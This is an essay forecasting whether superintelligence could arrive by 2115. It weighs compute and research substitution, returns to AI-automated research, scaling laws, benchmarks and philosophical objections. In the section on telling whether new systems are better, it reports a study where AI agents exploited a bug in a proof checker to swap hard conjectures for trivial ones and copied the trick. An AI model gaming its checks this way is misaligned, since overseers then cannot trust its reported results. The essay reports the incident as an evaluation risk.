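They then tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, because an idea for GPT-4 may need a much bigger test than an idea for GPT-2. The estimate in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace experiments at all.

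Both results come from the same history. As computing operations became cheaper, companies bought many more of them per researcher, which looks as if they were substituting compute for researchers. But the largest models grew so fast that running an experiment at close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which is what we would expect if researchers could do little without such experiments.

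The data don't let us determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% on experiments implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, not a third as much. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate if the true ratio had never changed, but nobody has shown that it stayed constant.

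The first estimate is also uncertain, because a different method of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### If compute for experiments stopped growing

A simple example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose the number of researchers and their compute both double every year, which is roughly the recent pace or a little below it. Research effort then also doubles every year, whatever σ is. Suppose also that software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a similar figure for OpenAI, 0.95 doublings. The example also uses that paper's assumption that compute has a weight of about one third and labour two thirds.

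Now compute stops growing, while the number of researchers keeps doubling for five years.

| Compute for experiments | σ | Research effort after five years | Software gain over five years | Gain in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | Any | 32 times | 32 times | 2.0 times |
| Stops growing | 2.58 | 18 times | 20 times | 1.8 times |
| Stops growing | 0 | No change | 4.5 times | 1.2 times |

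If σ is 2.58, the halt in hardware growth hardly matters after a few years, because additional researchers make up for it. If σ is 0, adding researchers doesn't help, but software still improves. Because effort had been doubling every year, all the work done before the halt equals only about 1.44 years of work at the latest rate. Five more years at that rate raise the total to 6.44, about 4.5 times as much. Each further year adds a smaller proportion to the total, so progress slows but never stops.

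The example is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out the gains from using old inventions at ever larger scale. Those gains would also stop growing.

Growth in compute is more likely to slow gradually than to stop. Whitfill and colleagues modeled such a slowdown, with compute for experiments as the only input to software progress. They measured AI by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that it completes half the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon's logarithm. Adding researchers as an input makes little difference, since the rate still falls by about 45%.

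In an analysis based on OpenAI's spending projections, AI would handle month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. But this result follows largely from the assumption that compute is the bottleneck, which is the point in dispute. And a delay of four years, or even ten, matters little for a deadline in 2115.

The low value of σ weakens the argument much more over such a long period. If extra researchers can't replace experiments and compute never grows again, 89 more years of work at a constant rate would improve software only about 63-fold. Even with a very good return of two efficiency doublings for each doubling of cumulative effort, the gain would be about 4,000-fold. Both gains are far below the ten-billion-fold benchmark.

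A high σ removes that ceiling only while the research workforce keeps multiplying. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling all the way to 2115, because even starting from one researcher, 33 doublings would exceed the world's population. So on these assumptions, if compute stopped growing for good, AI systems would have to do most of the research for software to deliver a ten-billion-fold gain.

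## How far could software go if hardware stood still?

If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing today, better software could probably still make AI hundreds or thousands of times more efficient by 2115. A ten-billion-fold gain, the benchmark used so far, is much less certain. Software would need to have that much room for improvement, and AI systems would have to do most of the research, because even a growing human workforce would fall far short. The best estimates on both points are close to what the benchmark requires, but they are all rough.

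### Eighty-nine years of slow growth

If software improved by a factor of 1.3 each year, the total gain by 2115 would be about 14-billion-fold, just past the ten-billion-fold benchmark. But the result is very sensitive to the rate. At a factor of 1.2 a year, the gain would be about 11-million-fold, and at 1.4 it would be about 10-trillion-fold.

The rate doesn't have to stay constant, and it probably wouldn't. Suppose that software efficiency now triples every year, and that its logarithmic growth rate halves every 15 years. By 2115 software would be improving by less than 2% a year, but the total gain would still be more than ten-billion-fold.

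Progress in linear programming software slowed down faster than that. Its speed went from doubling every year to doubling every six years. The midpoints of those two periods are only 15 years apart, so the growth rate halved roughly every six years. If AI software did the same, the total gain would level off at roughly 10,000-fold. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the fast early rate comes from one famous problem and the slow later rate is an average over many. But it shows that a high starting rate may not last over such a long period.

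### Learning as efficiently as a person

People learn with little computation, which is the best evidence that software has a lot of room to improve. An 18-year-old has lived for about 570 million seconds. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, a middling estimate, it has done about 6 × 10^23 operations by that age.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compares this figure with the computation needed to train GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time. It assumes that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, reaching 10^29 FLOP. If GPT-6 were then about as capable as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the same factor for language models.

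This is probably too high for the models that today's hardware can train. The Colossus 2 data centre, running at 40% of full speed, would need more than five years to do 10^29 operations. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 10,000-fold since GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the largest runs now probably use around 3 × 10^27, or 3,000 times the human figure. That ratio would be 30,000 if the brain does 10^14 operations a second and 300 if it does 10^16.

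One objection is that the calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years. This omission matters less for estimating how much computation learning takes, because the figure for a single training run also leaves out the years researchers spent finding a good design. But it matters a lot for whether researchers can find a design as good as the brain's, because evolution's search was enormous and nobody knows how much of it they would have to repeat.

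People and language models also differ in how they learn and what they know. A child learns by looking, moving and talking with people, while a language model learns mostly from text and ends up knowing something about nearly every subject, which no person does. If one training run produces the knowledge of a thousand specialists, it seems fair to divide the compute among them, which removes most of the gap. But the model still lacks some abilities that ordinary people have, so the comparison could also make it look better than it is.

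Forethought thinks software could surpass the brain. Humans spend only a small fraction of their time on focused study, and much of what they hear and read is poor teaching material. A brain also has to satisfy biological constraints that software doesn't. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that overcoming limitations like these could add another 4 to 10 factors of ten. Forethought adds this to the 5 factors of ten needed to match a person, for a total of 9 to 15, and takes the midpoint of 12, which is a trillion-fold improvement.

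Starting from a gap of 3,000 instead of 100,000 lowers the range to between 30 million and 30 trillion, with a midpoint of about 30 billion, which is close to the ten-billion-fold benchmark. But that midpoint isn't very reliable. A co-author of the estimate explained on the forum LessWrong that it came from asking people how efficiency could exceed the brain's and how large they guessed the gains would be. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's range.

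There might also be a limit that depends on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is AI capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise C only until A equals T. After that, C stays at T² until somebody builds more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI works like this. They point out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit growing hardware because hardware was growing. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need it to grow.

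### What a given amount of research buys

Even if there is enough room, somebody has to find the improvements. Economists often describe this with an idea production function, which Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort and dA/dt is how fast efficiency improves. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for example because some duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each improvement makes the next proportional improvement harder to find. The returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β.

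In the easiest case to follow, where λ is 1, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r. Doubling cumulative effort then multiplies efficiency by 1.4 when r is 0.5, by 2 when r is 1 and by 2.8 when r is 1.5.

The table shows the total gain by 2115 for three kinds of workforce. It assumes that research effort has doubled every year until now, as in the previous section's example, that researchers always have enough compute for experiments, and that software never reaches a limit. In the second row, the workforce grows 4% a year, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for human researchers in general. In the last row, AI systems do all the research. They start out equal to today's workforce, and their number rises in proportion to software efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

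| Who does the research | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of people | 8 times | 41 times | 63 times | 500 times |
| A workforce growing 4% a year | 24 times | 300 times | 560 times | 13,000 times |
| AI systems | 32 times | 50 million times | 6 × 10^26 times | No finite limit after 2.9 years |

When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling also takes twice as much work, so efficiency keeps doubling once a year. When r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work but the workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. The times add up to only 2.9 years, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. No real program can be infinitely efficient, so in practice software would reach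 its limit within about three years.

Human researchers fall far short of the benchmark in every column. AI systems reach it by 2115 if r is at least about 0.94, which means progress can slow down only slightly. The long deadline lowers the required r surprisingly little.

### The hardware that is already waiting

The AI workforce wouldn't have to start out equal to the human one. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg pointed out that if software takes longer than hardware, there will be plenty of computers to run the first human-level program, and more of them the longer the software takes. Its owners could run many copies at once, or run it much faster than a person thinks.

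A lot of that hardware already exists. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, Colossus 2 alone has the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if the AI costs about as much to run as it does today. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

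This changes the table a lot. If the AI workforce starts out a thousand times larger than the human one and does a thousand times as much useful research, it can reach the benchmark by 2115 even if r is only about 0.7. It would probably do less than that, because many copies of one model would have similar ideas and would have to share the same chips for their experiments, which was the main problem in the previous section. But the larger workforce would still be an advantage, and a halt in hardware wouldn't take it away.

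### Is r above 1?

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling every year, so they get an r of 1. Tadepalli uses the efficiency of running models instead of training them, and compares it with the number of staff at AI companies. His figures give an r slightly above 1.

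Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

The last three rows of this table keep Cunningham and colleagues' figure for research effort and change only the estimate of software progress.

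| Basis of the estimate | Software growth per year | Research growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 2.3 to 2.4 times | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three subfields | Varies | Varies | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all of training | 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, frontier scale | 2.5 times | 3 times | 0.83 |
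| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small scale | 1.5 times | 3 times | 0.37 |

The bottom two rows would deserve extra weight if hardware stood still, because they come from the study that looked most closely at how much software gains depend on scale. With an r of 0.83, AI systems that started out equal to today's workforce would improve software about 150,000-fold by 2115. If they started out ten times as productive, the improvement would be about eight-billion-fold, and that would be nearly enough. An r of 0.37 would be too low even if they started out a thousand times as productive.

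The figure of 1.5 times a year may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If that compute counts as research effort, effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and r is lower unless software progress has sped up to match. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they think AI still accounts for a small share of research spending, but they have no data on the share.

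MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude there is a roughly even chance that AI research done by AI would keep accelerating. That seems about right as the chance that r is above 1, since the estimates fall on both sides of 1. The chance that progress would accelerate in practice is lower, because r doesn't account for shortages of compute or data.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2022), in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that sustained acceleration is very unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold in that period,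 so companies had to do far more research to keep up the same pace. Thorstad thinks that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty as humans, because it comes from the problem itself.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, which is why the production function includes β. But that doesn't show that r is below 1, and for chips it was far above 1. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If productivity fell 18-fold while progress stayed steady, research effort must have grown 18-fold, or about four doublings, which makes r about 5. Denser chips don't design their own successors, so chip progress didn't explode. AI might design its own successor, so Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns supports his conclusion less well than it seems to.

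His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar in AI research. If a model's efficiency depends on two algorithms and AI systems can improve only one, progress will speed up for a while and then stall, because the other algorithm will account for nearly all the remaining computation. Some parts also have obvious limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

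Chan and colleagues mention two more bottlenecks. Training runs can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers there are. And after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers can partly get around both by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, and by having models learn from their own attempts at problems. The second method works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but may work much less well in biology. It also helps with AI research, where systems can test many changes quickly.

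Thorstad also warns against extending a curve that bends upwards. A 1960 model closely fitted the past growth of the world's population, but projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is about eight billion in 2026. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, and that growth in real systems usually flattens into an S-shape.

But a superintelligence by 2115 doesn't require a curve like that. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow to count as an explosion. At the same pace, it would grow about 25 trillionfold over 89 years. His paper gives good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within months of AGI, but much weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive this century.

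### How much research does AI do now?

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own, with only broad human supervision, and by August it did 26%. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and none directly measures how much faster AI is improving as a result.

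Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In April 2026 the model Claude Mythos Preview chose better next steps than human researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025. AI systems now generally beat people on optimisation problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

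Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or hardware. Their condition is

r × a × b > 1

where a is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort. The index combines many tests into one score, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The last term, b, is how much the score rises as software becomes more efficient, and they estimate it at 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency. With an r of 1, a has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. In other words, gaining a point takes about 15% more efficient software, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive for the next one to come just as quickly.

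They estimate that the true figure is around 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later Anthropic survey, staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

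Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But their conclusion also depends on r. If r were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the fourfold figure would be just enough. So the answer is most likely "not yet", but the data don't rule out the opposite.

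Feedback can still help a lot below the threshold at which progress sustains its own acceleration. If feedback stayed at 9% a point until 2115, with an r of 1 and no growth in staff or hardware, software would improve about 2,000-fold, compared with 63-fold in the first row of the earlier table. A ten-billion-fold improvement would require feedback of about 14% a point, which is only slightly below the threshold.

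Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when models were hardly any use for research. Chan and colleagues likewise think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. But several of them work at AI companies, and people outside those companies can't easily check this. The most useful numbers would be how much each company spends on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast its algorithms are improving, but companies publish very little of this.

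## Would more effective compute lead to superintelligence?

More effective compute would very likely make AI more capable, but nobody knows how much superintelligence requires or whether today's methods could achieve it. So far, exponentially growing inputs have produced fairly steady gains on broad measures of ability. In chess, steady gains were enough to take computers past the best humans. The most serious doubts concern abilities that nobody tests well, and most of these doubts apply to current methods rather than to machines in general.

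### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as developers use more compute, more data or a larger model. In the MIT study's formula for Transformers, the avoidable part of the error is proportional to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the avoidable error by about 19%. Halving it takes about 1,700 times as much compute, and a ten-billion-fold increase would still leave about 12%.

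Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws have predicted the performance of much larger models in the same family remarkably well, though they have failed in some other settings. But these laws predict a model's error in predicting text, and a small change in that error can make a large difference to what the model can do. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 11% of the tasks. At 90% it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

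*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a rougher but more useful calculation, because its scores come from tests of ability. On its average estimate of the benefit from compute, a 500-fold increase in effective compute would raise a model's score by about as much as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A ten-billion-fold increase might therefore add only about 3.7 such gaps, or between about two and five if each generation of Llama models gets its own estimate.

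### Steady gains in chess

Chess has a much longer record. A player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64% of the time. In a 2018 blog post, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. Over the same period, the programs' computing power and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially.

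The post uses this to question whether AI that designs better AI would cause an intelligence explosion. If exponential gains in a designer's intelligence bring only linear gains in what it can design, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The post also points out that computing power had already grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human life. Health, for example, improved far more slowly than computers did.

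This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion but a much weaker one against superintelligence by 2115. A chess program rated 400 points below the world champion would score about 9% against him, and one rated 400 points above would score about 91%. If programs gained 50 points a year, they would close that 800-point gap in 16 years. Deep Blue played at the champion's level in 1997, and chess programs' ratings kept rising for the next two decades.

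Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. Every 100 Elo points multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) similarly argues in *The Singularity* that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. The claim about 2115 depends less on the shape of the curve than on whether it gets far enough above human level in time.

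But chess is an unusually easy case. The rules never change and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself. Someone who designs a drug or negotiates a treaty may wait years to find out whether it worked. A superintelligent AI would have to be far better than people in virtually every domain, including those where feedback is slow and expensive.

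### How far AI has come

Broad tests of AI show much the same pattern as chess. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 16 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each tenfold increase has recently added about 14 points, a little more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

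Time horizons have instead grown exponentially. An AI's time horizon is how long people need for the software tasks that it completes half the time. METR's table in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The January table implied a doubling every three months since 2024, but later estimates are closer to four months.

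These numbers have serious limits. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that fails half the time is also far from one that people could leave to work alone.

The trend in task length was measured on tasks of up to two working days, so it is weak evidence about projects that take a decade. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligent system has to beat tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which is at least 200 million hours of work. If the trend continued, task length would grow from 16 hours to 200 million in about 24 doublings, which would take eight years at the recent pace. Even with one doubling every three and a half years, it would get there before 2115. But this calculation treats the work of many people as one very long task, and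 the two aren't the same.

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing general ability. It puts a system into small, unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The gap between the scores shows how much the software around a model can add. Progress on this test has been extremely fast by either score, but the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra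 is AGI.

None of these measures could identify a superintelligence. ARC-AGI-3 stops at a level that people already reach, METR is running out of long enough tasks, and no score on the Epoch index marks the start of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test of general ability above the human level is an unsolved problem. The tests also provide little evidence about the ability to do physical work, run an organisation for years or win people's trust, and wisdom and social skills are hard to score even in people.

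Some recent achievements go beyond what any test requires. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They also cite a November 2026 paper with a proposed, computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. These results are impressive, but as with chess, a computer can do much of the checking in these fields.

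### From human level to far beyond it

Even an AI that matched people at everything would fall short of the claim about 2115. Chalmers set out the rest of the argument in three premises:

1. Somebody will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards there will be an AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be a superintelligence, which he suggests might be as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

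Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it much faster. The main objection is that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. An essay for Edge puts this objection in terms of computation, suggesting that an artificial version of human intelligence would need nearly as much computation as evolution used. That looks less likely now than it did before language models. Their developers have almost certainly used far less computation than evolution did, partly because the models learn from text that evolved minds have written.

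The second premise relies on the fact that people can usually improve a technology once it works. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Not every method is extendible. For example, a more accurate copy of a human brain would be more like the original, not more intelligent. Humans could also be close to the upper limit of intelligence, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just there.

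The third premise comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one that was better still. His argument works only if a more intelligent designer can make a proportionally more intelligent successor. If instead the first generation improved on its makers by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, no generation would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original makers.

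If every generation were the full 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent, which is Chalmers's example of a fixed multiple that might count as superintelligence. At a year and a half per generation, this would take about 74 years. Under this slow version of Good's argument, superintelligence could therefore still exist by 2115, but only if AGI arrived by about 2041. It is far from clear what being 100 times as intelligent would mean, and Chalmers accepts that the argument depends on a sensible way to measure intelligence.

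Chalmers also asks whether other abilities would improve along with the ability to design AI. Programming skill might grow enormously while the ability to make peace or solve social problems hardly changed. That worry has become more concrete since 2010, because AI's most impressive results are now in programming and mathematics. He replies that a system good at design could build others with the abilities it lacks. This is plausible where somebody can tell whether the new system is better.

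Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to prevent superintelligence, because people may decide not to build it, or AIs may have reasons not to build their successors. Genewein and colleagues think accidents, public anger or regulation could slow AI down, although economic and military competition encourages faster development. A ban would have to last a very long time to keep superintelligence from existing by 2115, but that is possible.

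### Four routes and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and AI developers could follow several at once.

| Route | How it would work | What could slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more compute, larger models and more data | Money, energy, chips or good data run short, or current methods reach a ceiling |
| New paradigms | Researchers find methods very different from today's | Ideas get harder to find, and a new method may show its value only at an expensive scale |
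| Collectives | Many AGIs work together, as people do in companies | Costs rise with the size of the group, and coordination takes up more of its effort |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems help to build better AI systems | Experiments and hardware take time and money, and models may stop improving or get worse when they learn from their own output |

Collectives depend most directly on effective compute, which determines how many copies of an AGI can run at once. Each copy could quickly and exactly pass on what it had learned. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly, but an AI at the head of a company could in principle talk to every worker. This would help most with problems that split into many parts, and might do little for a problem that needs one very good idea.

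An obstacle that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier could affect scaling in particular. They imagine a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to reach general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or calculus. Current models learn those concepts from people, who took centuries to develop them. If AI can't form new concepts of its own, each model might stay near the human level however much compute it used. AI might learn to form them from experiments, but then the speed of the experiments would limit progress.

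Another obstacle is the difficulty for developers of telling whether a new system is really better. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the program that checked the proofs, which let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating and tried to alert the organisers. If this can happen in mathematics, where checking is comparatively easy, it will probably be a bigger problem in fields where experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

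### Do language models have a ceiling?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks that language models lack things that intelligence needs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes three limits. The first is that predicting every detail works for text but not for the physical world. A model can give a probability to each possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

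His second point is that a language model on its own has no proper world model, meaning a way to predict the results of its actions. People use such models to plan in new situations. The third limit is that developers pay experts to write good answers for further training, but those answers can't cover every question people might ask. A system that seems brilliant on familiar questions can fail on a simple one that was missing from its training.

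LeCun's alternative is a system that learns which details to ignore and predicts only the rest. Physicists do this when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following each molecule. LeCun and his colleagues call their version the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

The results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against the third limit, because its games are unfamiliar and the best systems now solve most of them. LeCun also accepts that some current systems do more than a pure language model, because they generate many possible answers and use a second network to choose among them. But the first two limits are mainly about the physical world, which small games on a screen test poorly, and LeCun's case for them is still fairly strong.

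In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi passed a certain size. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same simple method works for any number of discs, so a system that had really learned it should be able to keep applying it. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that seven attempts to explain the result away fall short.

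Apple tested models that are now well out of date, and METR has found that newer models can complete much longer tasks. But newer models still do worse as tasks get longer, so the weakness remains. If models kept improving by a constant factor, it would eventually become unimportant for most purposes, unless some tasks need a kind of reasoning that these models can't learn.

Neither objection is a reason to think superintelligence is impossible. LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. If language models can't lead to superintelligence, researchers have 89 years to find another approach, and they could use much of the same hardware. But the argument would be weaker, because past gains in effective compute came from improving a particular kind of model, and we could no longer infer much from them about how fast its replacement would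 improve.

### Is there a proof that it can't work?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further. They claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like intelligence by machine learning, whether with present methods or future ones. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any such method and has perfect data about how people behave in different situations. The engineer's task is to find a program of limited length that picks a plausible human response at least slightly more often than chance would.

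The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is to decide, given a set of examples with yes-or-no answers, whether some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Computer scientists have shown that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows too fast to be practical as the examples get larger. A fast method that could learn from any data would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, because Dr. Ingenia could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program did better than guessing. So no such method can exist.

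Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof's mistake is in the words "any data". The proof covers almost every source of data that a computer could imitate efficiently, including sources that scramble their answers with a secret code. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that no method can learn human behaviour.

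Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no computer can learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He claims only that nobody has proved AGI impossible. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for a method whose built-in assumptions suit that behaviour.

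Guerzhoy's reply is convincing. Proving that the perfect solution is out of reach also does little to show that very good solutions are. Perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer could handle, but LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people. And a superintelligence doesn't have to behave like a person to outperform one. Van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, and they apply their conclusion to "the next few decades or so", which is much shorter than the 89 years until 2115.

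### Could any machine do it?

A few objections would apply to every kind of machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought involves something no ordinary computer can do. Chalmers answers that a machine doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, and if he is right, engineers might build a device that uses them too. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could behave just like a person without understanding anything. That may be true, but Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine that outperformed everyone would count even if it understood nothing.

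The remaining possibility is that some non-physical process affects human behaviour and that no machine can reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

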